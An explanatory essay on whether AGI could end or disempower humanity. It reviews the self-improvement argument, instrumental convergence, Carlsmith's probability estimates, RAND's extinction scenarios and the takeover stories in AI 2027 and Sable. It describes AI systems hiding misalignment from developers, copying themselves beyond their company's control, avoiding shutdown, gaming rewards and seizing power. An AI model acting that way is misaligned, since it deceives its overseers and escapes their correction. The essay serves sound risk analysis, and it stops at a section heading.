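# Could artificial general intelligence end or disempower humanity? The proposed causal chains and the argument from self-improvement

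## What is claimed when people say AGI could end or disempower humanity?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems could wipe out the human species, or leave it permanently unable to rebuild its civilisation or steer its own future. The idea goes back to a short argument from the 1960s about machines that design better machines. Philosophers, computer scientists and AI companies now debate it and agree on little. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical literature, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe views ranging from those of a small, vocal group who think extinction is the default result of advanced AI to those of sceptics who doubt the risk is large enough to matter much. They advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that the risk is plausible, not to prove it.

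Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work that skilled humans can do. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Bales and colleagues point out that the argument for danger depends on whether a system is good at tasks that bring power, such as spreading misinformation, developing weapons or making money on the stock market. Neither the argument nor the two definitions require the system to be conscious or have human-like desires. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes months or less, while a slow one takes years or decades.

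Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. An aim here need only be a result that the system's behaviour tends towards. Misalignment already happens on a small scale. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and training then makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers wanted a program to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for scoring points, and it steered the boat in circles to collect points instead of winning. In another experiment the reward was sound, but a system that had learned to pick up shields in a game with monsters kept collecting them in places without monsters. Misalignment also comes in degrees. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of a system that sets slightly too much value on people drinking green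 tea. Such a system would be misaligned but would hardly threaten anyone.

### Three outcomes that need separate evidence

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "the end of humanity". It is easy to argue for one of them and end up making a claim about another.

Human extinction means the death of every human. If an AI-designed disease killed nine in every ten people, it would be the worst disaster in history, but more than 800 million people would survive. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how those survivors would also die, even though they would live far apart, depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and be trying to stay alive.

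Irreversible collapse leaves people alive but permanently unable to restore a viable civilisation. Even if power grids and factories failed across the world for fifty years, the survivors' grandchildren might still be able to rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that permanence needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that a collapse would be deep and long. Recovery would not have to reproduce today's institutions or technology.

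Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses influence over its future and has no realistic way to regain it. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares this to the position of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Gorillas still exist, and people could likewise be numerous and well fed while AI systems made all the important decisions. People can often take back decisions they delegate, so evidence that governments and firms hand decisions to AI does not establish the claim that people could one day be unable to take those decisions back.

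Existential catastrophe is the umbrella term for all three. Sienicki and Sienicki also put the separation into a formula. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, E the event that at least one of the three outcomes occurs, and Q the probability that humanity escapes all three even though C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

If, to use invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe were 10 per cent and the chance of escaping the permanent outcomes afterwards were 95 per cent, the first term would be 0.5 per cent (0.10 × 0.05). Evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe raises P(C) but may have no bearing on Q. The last term covers futures in which people lose their influence gradually, without a disaster.

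### The classic argument

The argument from self-improvement began with I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He was hopeful about this, and opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

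In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treated what Good had considered certain as an open question about returns, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by reinvesting what it has. He also argued that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving system could largely decide what happens to life on Earth. Bostrom's book gives a simple equation for the speed of such growth and adds an account of why a superintelligence might endanger people even if nobody built it to do so.

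Put together, their contributions give an argument in six steps.

1. Developers build AGI. Since AI research is intellectual work, the new system can do that too.
2. The system improves itself, or designs a better successor, which designs a better one still. This is recursive self-improvement.
3. The gains do not run out early, and the process ends in superintelligence. If it runs fast, people have little time to notice trouble and respond.
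4. The superintelligence has aims that differ from ours. Yudkowsky holds that human values are too intricate to fit into an instruction such as "make humans happy", so anything short of a very full specification leaves out something important.
5. It gains decisive power. In the terms of *Superintelligence*, the first such system might obtain a "decisive strategic advantage" and form a singleton, a world order with only one effective agency at the top.
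6. Humanity dies or loses control, because the system removes people who might interfere with it or takes the resources on which they live.

Thorstad sets out one version of the argument, in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes six claims about the world by 2070. The first two are that it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act towards goals, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. The third is that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans, that this will scale up to the disempowerment of all humanity, and that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Each claim is conditional on the ones before it, so Carlsmith multiplies their six probabilities to get the probability of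 the conclusion.

Those premises do not include recursive self-improvement. Bales and colleagues likewise treat the intelligence explosion as one of several reasons to expect AI systems with great power. Software is easy to copy, so a very large population of merely capable systems might gain power by cooperating. People might also hand power to AI systems because the systems are useful, as when a military lets AI control its drones.

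Anyone making this claim also has to explain why people would deploy something so dangerous. Bales and colleagues mention competition between companies and between governments, disbelief in the danger, and deceptive alignment, in which a system appears safe during development but becomes dangerous once in use.

### Why intelligence might not bring good aims

Steps 4 and 5 depend on two claims that Bostrom named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to another goal. Both claims can be illustrated by a system whose only final goal is to calculate as many decimal places of pi as it can.

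The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. On that definition, the pi system could become a better planner than any human and still have no goal except more digits. Yudkowsky argues for the thesis by describing how such an agent could be built, using paperclips instead of pi. If a machine can work out which actions would lead to the most paperclips, then making it carry out those actions produces an agent that seeks paperclips. The better the machine is at working out those actions, the more powerful the agent is.

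This thesis is about which minds are possible, and it does not imply that a superintelligence will have a strange goal. Bostrom does think, however, that a system that values only digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with humane values. According to Bales and colleagues, Müller and Cannon reject the definition of intelligence behind the thesis, arguing that a system able to threaten humanity would need a richer intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its own goals and change them. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

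Instrumental convergence is the claim that capable agents with very different final goals would have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Suppose a system's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It can calculate more digits with more computers, none if someone switches it off, and probably fewer if someone rewrites its goal. It therefore has reason to acquire hardware, keep running and protect its goal from alteration, though it values none of these for its own sake. The reasons stay much the same if the goal is curing a disease or making paperclips. Bostrom adds better reasoning and better technology to the list. His conclusion that matters for step 6 is that the pi system might cooperate with people as long as this yielded more digits, and turn against them once it expected more digits without them. But he adds that an agent may have much weaker reasons to expand if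 it faces rivals of similar strength or if new resources are hard to acquire.

Researchers disagree about how far the claim extends. Thorstad separates three statements that writers often conflate: that power would help with most goals, that many intelligent agents will in fact pursue power, and that many will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. The classic argument needs the third statement, and he thinks its leading defences do not establish it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He models agents that choose whatever best serves their goals, and calls something a convergent instrumental goal if an agent with randomly generated final goals would more likely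 than not pursue it. Power meets this test to some degree under several definitions. But in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without already knowing the agent's goals, so the result is often of little use for prediction. It is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

### The criticism, and the reply that the gaps are worrying

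Critics make three complaints about the argument as a whole: it names no mechanism, it gives no date, and it assumes explosive growth.

The complaint about mechanism is that the classic argument describes no events between "a superintelligence gains power" and "everyone dies". Even Sienicki and Sienicki, who think the danger deserves study, hold that each link in such a chain needs its own empirical or theoretical argument. The investor Marc Andreessen goes much further. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs his reasoning as a list of premises, he regards claims without testable hypotheses, predictive models or any way to falsify them as religious speculation, not science. He also thinks it is contradictory to imagine a machine capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails it.

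Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth), but nobody did. Carlsmith gives 2070 as a deadline for the whole series of events but doesn't date the individual events. Yudkowsky lists the timing of an intelligence explosion among the things that people would like to know but probably cannot. To a critic, this looks like a prediction that can never be refuted by the passage of time.

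The third complaint is about steps 2 and 3, and Good's word "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better machine, each improvement may be harder than the last. Yudkowsky himself quotes a 2010 review in which Anders Sandberg found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". He also describes the opposite case, an "intelligence fizzle" in which each further gain takes exponentially more computing power. In separate work, Thorstad directly disputes the assumptions about growth.

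Defenders of the argument answer that such gaps are a reason for concern. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, compared AI with other dangers. Researchers can use statistics to put a small annual probability on an asteroid strike, and physicists can use a precise, well-confirmed theory to rule out some imagined laboratory disasters. Nobody can do either for AI, and he concluded that this makes an AI catastrophe more worrying.

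Another reply concerns the mechanism. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could devise plans that do not readily occur to people, perhaps using undiscovered physical phenomena. People could predict its instrumental goals but not the actions it took to reach them. Yudkowsky makes the same point with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could foresee that it would win but not which moves it would make. If they had known exactly where it would move, they would have been at least as good at chess themselves. If that comparison holds, people facing a stronger opponent should not expect to be able to describe the mechanism Andreessen asks for.

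## What would it take to kill every human?

Even if nobody can predict a superintelligence's plan, people can ask which physical means could kill everyone. Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, tried to answer this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025). They asked whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to. They excluded collapse, disempowerment and any disaster that left enough survivors to continue the species.

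Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes its method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to refute it by working out in detail how an AI might use nuclear war, disease and climate change. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but finding none would prove much less, since an AI might use a method the team had not examined.

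### Why even enormous death tolls leave survivors

Vermeer gives the example of a pathogen that kills 99.99 per cent of people. Out of 8 billion, 800,000 would survive. He thinks even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, the pathogen would have to kill 99.99995 per cent.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
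| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.99995% | 4,000 |

These totals can overstate the survivors' prospects, because they don't show how scattered the survivors would be. If people survived through luck or a rare immunity, a city of 10 million would have about 1,000 survivors and a village of 500 would probably have none. Many of the 800,000 would be alone, and they would have to find food and each other before they could raise children.

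Isolation would make extinction harder. A pathogen that killed everyone it infected but failed to reach one person in a hundred would leave 80 million alive, many of them in intact communities. Vermeer expects communities to cut themselves off once they realise that a pandemic threatens the whole species. The last survivors would be much harder to kill than the first few billion victims, because they would be the people the first attack had missed and they would know they were in danger.

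*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a University of Cambridge review of the possible causes, sets a similar standard. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave the rest unable to feed themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time. The review cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas, yet indigenous peoples still live there. Some scholars think part of humanity would survive an asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago, at the end of the age of the dinosaurs.

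Surviving for a few years would not guarantee recovery, however. Vermeer and his colleagues warn that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Humanity could thus die out long after the original catastrophe, from a drought or an epidemic that a larger population would have survived.

### RAND's three scenarios

**Nuclear war.** Vermeer imagines an AI that somehow launches all of the roughly 12,000 warheads in the world. The explosions could not hit everyone, because people live too far apart, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland with radiation. The remaining danger is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and harvests fail. Vermeer argues that the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, but a smaller amount might still kill everyone. Climate models give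 more direct evidence, though their results differ. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one team that expects more than 5 billion deaths from a war between Russia and the United States, and another that expects much less soot and a milder outcome. Even the first estimate leaves between 2 and 3 billion people alive.

The RAND team also considered how an AI could start such a war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people in charge with propaganda or false sensor data, or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) quotes the team's judgement that strict safeguards prevent this "at present", and their warning that this could change if governments bring AI into the decision chain. The conclusion that people would survive depends on the number of warheads and on where people live, so it would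 hold even if every safeguard failed.

**Pathogens.** The team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, and could not rule them out (quoted in The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). Vermeer thinks that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed almost everyone it infected, and that an AI could help it spread quickly around the world. The main obstacle is isolated communities, which an AI would have to find and kill after the pandemic had already killed the people who run power stations and repair data centres.

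**Geoengineering** means deliberately changing the climate. The team thought ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes would leave nowhere on Earth fit for people to live. Because dispersal would not protect people from this, the team called the scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

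The study's sceptical tone makes that result easy to miss. The researchers set out to show that nobody could describe an extinction scenario, but they described one that seems physically possible. They could not explain why it would take an AI to carry it out, and The Sociable quotes their admission that it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental". The scenario would require a few hundred million tonnes of gas, which is less than the world's annual output of plastic. But an industry of anything like that size would be hard to hide, and people could shut down the factories before enough gas had escaped.

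### What an AI would need

The RAND team identified four requirements common to these scenarios, and concluded that an AI lacking any one of them would fail:

- It would need the objective of causing human extinction.
- It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It would need to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not discover the plan.
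- It would need to keep running without people to maintain it.

Observers can also look for evidence that the requirements on the list are being met. Robots that can repair a power grid without human help would provide a good deal of evidence about the fourth requirement, while an AI system that can hold a fluent conversation provides little. A separate RAND paper raises the possibility that a single software update could let hostile AI systems use millions of robots as physical bodies. It adds that existing security practices could reduce the danger if owners apply them properly.

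An actor might also combine methods, so that no single method would have to kill everyone. The team accepted that this could make extinction more likely. But the actor would still have to operate after society had collapsed, and people would have more preparations to detect.

The first requirement, an intention to cause extinction, is the most debatable. According to the RAND report, extinction is not plausible in any of the three scenarios without it. In the geoengineering scenario, the report's reasoning is that production on such a scale would have to be deliberately concealed, so it could not happen by accident. That is sensible if people can still stop the project. But the classic argument does not require an intention to kill anyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a system that changes the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes and kills people because it is indifferent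 to their survival. The pi system, for instance, might cover farmland with computers.

To address the physical threats, Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. These measures would protect people whether the attacker was an AI, a government or a terrorist group. He also supports research on AI safety, partly because it would reduce smaller and more certain harms. He opposes halting AI development because he thinks people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. This last recommendation depends on how much risk people should accept for those benefits, which the team did not set out to measure, so it does not follow from the analysis of warheads and pathogens.

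### How other assessments compare

ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly concludes that nuclear war would probably not cause extinction directly, but would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. He is more doubtful than Vermeer about disease, and knows of no credible research that describes a plausible path from a natural pandemic to extinction. He reports that opinions on engineered diseases vary widely. Two researchers consider the likelihood of full extinction "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk at 1 in 30 over the coming century.

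His review also covers a biological danger that fits RAND's account less well. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for an end to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. The group thinks such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If so, a community that avoided infection could still lose its crops and livestock. Nobody has built these bacteria, and the scientists warned of a risk "of unprecedented scope and scale" but did not show that everyone would die.

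On climate change, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill consider the direct risk of extinction very low, while other researchers complain that few people have studied the worst cases. He does not discuss the deliberate release of industrial gases, so his review neither supports nor contradicts RAND's strongest scenario. He also considers how disasters might reinforce each other, and concludes that total extinction "remains a very high bar" even for several threats together.

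Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six from all causes, and at one in ten from misaligned AI alone. The AI estimate is so high partly because an AI could notice who is left and try again. Dispersal protects people less from such an opponent than from an asteroid, which strikes once, or a virus, which spreads without a plan.

The estimates are weak evidence, though. Ord offers his as a guide to the order of magnitude, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it is reasonable to see some guesswork in them. He also cites a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Depending on the question's wording, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause extinction "or an equivalently bad outcome". Someone who expected permanent disempowerment but thought extinction almost impossible could have given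 that answer. The term "p(doom)", popular shorthand for a person's estimate of the danger, is ambiguous in the same way. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use it for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society.

A newer assessment seems to go further than either RAND or ÓhÉigeartaigh. In October 2026 a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* sorted hundreds of health threats into four levels. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100* reports that the top level contains threats that could lead to human extinction by 2100. The commission placed two there: nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to develop biological weapons. Climate change and natural pandemics are one level down.

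The RAND team and the commission do disagree about nuclear war, since the RAND team considered famine after a nuclear winter and still expected survivors. But the commission assigns levels by how much harm a threat could do, so the top level does not imply that extinction is likely. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) includes a statement that both dangers remain unlikely. The AI threat on the commission's list also involves people misusing a tool, so it would exist even if no AI system ever pursued aims of its own.

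### What experiments show about AI and biology

Researchers can more easily test whether AI can help someone make a biological weapon than whether it could kill everyone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in summer 2025. One group could use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and the comparison group relied on the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus.

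The main measure was the share of people who completed this sequence of work. About four people (5.2 per cent) did so in the group with AI and about five (6.6 per cent) in the group without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a considerable effect in either direction.

The participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. The trial does not support the claim that these models turned novices into competent virologists, but it cannot rule out that they gave useful help.

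The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. It also tested only novices, so it cannot show how much AI would help trained scientists, who already have the practical skills that novices lack and might gain more from help with design. The RAND team thought recent progress in AI could transform the design of synthetic pathogens, according to the Los Angeles Times, but in its scenario people still oversaw and carried out the attack.

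In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had blocked attempts to use them for malicious purposes, including research that could have led to biological weapons. In one case its systems refused to help with a proposal to make a mosquito-borne virus progressively more harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines. The case shows that people ask for dangerous help and that safeguards sometimes stop them, but not how many similar requests went unnoticed or, since the systems refused, whether the help would have worked.

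A very large benefit in a future trial would be a serious reason to expect more deadly outbreaks. But an attacker who could make a pathogen would still have to reach the people who had isolated themselves.

### If an AI were already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND asked the wrong question. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the reply it published the following month, objects that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods. Its main criticism is about the order of events. Conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. They first show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless, and only then decide what happens to the population.

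The group's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. It killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or roughly one in 8,000, and the Netherlands then surrendered. The group argues that an AI with similar control over humanity could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It could order some people to kill others, or invent a harmless-sounding reason for a small team to make weapons. If the first attempt failed, it could try again a century later.

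An AI that already governed the world would have only one of RAND's four requirements left to meet, a reason to kill people or indifference to whether they lived. Its control of the factories and weapons would satisfy the second requirement. It would have less need to deceive anyone, because nobody could stop it. It could take decades to build machines that maintained its hardware, using human labour until they were ready. Geoengineering would also become much more practical, since the main difficulty was hiding the factories from people who could close them.

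The Rotterdam comparison is less convincing. The figure leaves out the deaths in the rest of the campaign, and the Dutch faced a large army that was already in their country. They also surrendered expecting that most of them would live. People who believed that an AI meant to kill them all would have no such reason to surrender, so the AI would have to hide its intentions at least until its control was secure. German control of the Netherlands lasted only five years, but it ended because other countries were still fighting. If humanity had lost control everywhere, it would have no allies to wait for.

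Commenters on the reply raised a different objection. One complained that it moved the goalposts, because RAND had deliberately studied methods of extinction and not methods of conquest. Another asked for a concrete example of what an AI would do. The group answered that control does make killing everyone easier, since whoever has it can do what they like with the population. That is true, and it exposes a real limit of RAND's study, which mostly considers an AI acting against people who can still resist. But it also transfers most of the difficulty to an earlier step. For this route,

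P(extinction) = P(AI gains lasting control) × P(everyone dies, given that control)

The Observatory gives good reasons to think the second probability could be far higher than RAND's scenarios suggest. Those reasons do not put it close to 1, because an AI with secure control might have no reason to kill anyone and might leave people alive but permanently disempowered. The first probability now most needs an argument, and a surrender to a human army is a poor guide to how an AI system that starts on computers owned and guarded by people could gain control.

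## How could an AI system take power from humans?

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes. Carlsmith (2021) argued from six premises that a takeover could end in existential catastrophe, and assigned a probability to each premise. He wrote the report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. His argument doesn't require a single system to rule the world. Many AI systems could compete with each other and still exclude people from power, just as no single human rules the world but chimpanzees have no say in what happens to it.

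### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand reasonably well what they could do if they gained power over people. A system could have all three properties and still be worse than people at many other things, so it need not be an AGI. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates his argument, adds the precondition that some systems know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

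Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, and the last column multiplies them.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
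| Some unsafe ones seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5 per cent and would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note to the report raising his estimate to more than 10 per cent, but he gave only the new total. He considers all these numbers rough and unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the argument in the Alignment Newsletter, got 3 per cent with his own numbers, then decided that about 4 would be fairer. Some people object to multiplying a long series of estimates in this way.

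The disagreements that matter most are about how hard it is to make these systems safe and whether people could stop the unsafe ones, the two premises put at 40 per cent. Doubling either probability would raise the total to about 10 per cent, and doubling both would raise it to about 21. If such systems were certain to arrive by 2070, and nothing else changed, the total would rise only to 7.9 per cent.

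Carlsmith distinguishes a fully safe system, which would not seek power in any situation it could possibly meet, from one that is safe in practice, which would not seek power in the situations it actually meets. He expects full safety to be very difficult to achieve, but developers have more ways to achieve safety in practice. They can limit a system's abilities, control where it works, and train it heavily against any attempt to seize power that they can observe. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many problems, unless a system deliberately hides them. For these reasons, he gives this premise a probability of only 40 per cent.

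To explain why people might use unsafe systems anyway, he imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees far cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment. The chimpanzees do not care about human welfare, but with the right rewards they will design a vaccine or plan an election campaign. During a pandemic, the pressure to use them would be enormous. Politicians and companies that refused their help would lose to rivals who accepted it, and the chimpanzees would gain more and more contact with the outside world.

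Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave first, in ways that people notice. He calls these incidents warning shots, and the chance that people will respond well to them is one reason he does not consider the fourth premise more likely. But he gives several reasons not to rely on them. A developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. More capable systems should also be better at predicting when they would be caught, so incidents could become rarer even if the systems' aims had not improved. Some developers might also see the danger and carry on. Governments learned about the greenhouse effect decades ago, and emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote.

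The fifth premise covers the largest jump, from a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. After a disaster on that scale, governments might ban whole classes of automated systems. Carlsmith points out that people have held back from technologies before: nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in some countries, and people have largely avoided human cloning. But an unsafe system might wait to act until people could no longer stop it. Careful developers' safe systems might also be slower or more expensive than reckless rivals' unsafe ones, which would make it harder to use AI to defend against AI.

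Carlsmith gives the last premise 95 per cent rather than 100 because a future run by AI systems might turn out to be good. Very intelligent systems might come to share similar, decent values, though he doubts it. A program built to lose at chess would not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, as it became more intelligent.

### Two takeover stories

Carlsmith lists ways an AI system might gain power but does not describe a sequence of events. Two well-known works from 2025 describe such sequences.

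Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its takeover ending, a fictional American company finds evidence that its best AI system is working against its developers. A committee votes to keep using the system because a Chinese competitor is close behind. The system designs a successor that is loyal to it, and the successor wins officials' trust by being extremely useful. Because each government fears the other, both let AI systems direct a rapid build-up of robots and factories. The American and Chinese systems secretly reach an agreement. When the robots can run the economy, the AI systems no longer need people and kill them. In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down and people stay in control.

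Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. Most of the book is general argument, but its middle part is a story about a system called Sable. Sable conceals its plans from the company that trained it and copies itself to computers outside the company's control. It steals money and recruits people over the internet, some of whom don't know they are working for an AI. It then causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for medicine and labour. After years of growth, it develops technology that makes people unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that real events would not follow their story.

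The table compares how each work supports the steps of its case. "Illustrated" means that the step happens in a story and the work doesn't separately argue that it is likely.

| Step | Carlsmith | *AI 2027* | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build AI that is capable enough | Assumed at 65%, from forecasts made elsewhere | Argued in separate forecasts | Possibility argued, then assumed |
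| Its aims conflict with ours | Argued | Argued, then illustrated | Argued |
| People deploy it, or it escapes | Argued | Illustrated | Illustrated |
| It gains money, computers and human help | Argued in outline | Illustrated | Illustrated |
| It no longer needs human workers | Assumed to be possible | Illustrated | Illustrated |
| People fail to stop it | Argued to be uncertain (40%) | Illustrated | Argued by comparison, then illustrated |
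| Everyone dies | Not part of the claim | Illustrated | Argued, then illustrated |

All three works argue for the conflict of aims, but they rely much more on illustration for the steps that take a system from computers into the physical world. A story can still show that these steps fit together, and it gives critics specific claims to dispute. But each added detail makes the story less likely to come true, even if the detail makes it more convincing.

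For the sixth step, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to people of an earlier century who face weapons they could not have imagined. The comparison supports the claim that people might not see the decisive move coming, but it doesn't show that a newly trained system could obtain such weapons, because the better-armed side in the comparison has them from the start.

The two stories also depend on different failures. In *AI 2027*, governments willingly provide the factories, so the system doesn't have to build an industrial base in secret. The plausibility of that story depends largely on whether frightened governments would hand over so much so quickly. Sable starts without such permission, and its story depends more on people failing to notice what it is doing. Evidence that governments would refuse to give AI control of factories would count heavily against the first story but only a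 little against the second.

### Checking the steps against possible barriers

Sienicki and Sienicki list questions to ask about any story in which an AI system takes power from humans. They ask what the system is capable of, how much it can do without human approval, what it has access to, how long it can keep working and how well it can adapt when people oppose it. They also ask which safeguards should have stopped it and why they failed. They do not treat every item as essential, since one brief action could do lasting damage, and they assign no numbers.

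Accounts of superintelligence are most often vague about what the system can access. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same model can be harmless in an isolated test and dangerous when connected to company systems. A system that only has permission to read a database has no approved way to change it, however intelligent the system is. It would need to find a flaw in the software or persuade somebody with wider permissions to act on its advice. A convincing account of a takeover has to explain which of these happens and why nobody reverses it.

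In *AI 2027*, people give the AI its access. The company lets the system do research, and officials later give its successor authority over industry. The main safeguard works at first, because the developers find evidence of misalignment, but the committee doesn't act on it. Sable faces more barriers. Its company must miss the warning signs and fail to contain it, and then banks, computer owners and police must fail to trace what it does next. The story would be less plausible if these barriers were independent, but a single ability, such as skill at deception, might defeat several of them.

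*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws similar routes as flowcharts from a hazard to an event to a consequence. For a sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it makes biological weapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin based this flowchart on a work of fiction. He notes that arguments for a sudden takeover usually present catastrophe as the default result once a superintelligence exists, without describing the physical steps. The safeguards he proposes for this route mostly apply at the beginning, such as halting development when AI systems approach dangerous levels of automated research. That makes sense if nobody could stop a superintelligence later, but it also means we can learn little from the flowchart about whether later safeguards would work.

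Chin compares a sudden takeover to the 1973 military coup in Chile. After planning in secret, the armed forces overthrew an elected government and set up a dictatorship that lasted 17 years. He suggests that an AI system might one day organise something similar remotely. The example shows how quickly an established government can fall, but the Chilean officers already commanded soldiers who obeyed them. An AI system would have to win that obedience or replace the soldiers with machines.

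### What intelligence could and could not obtain

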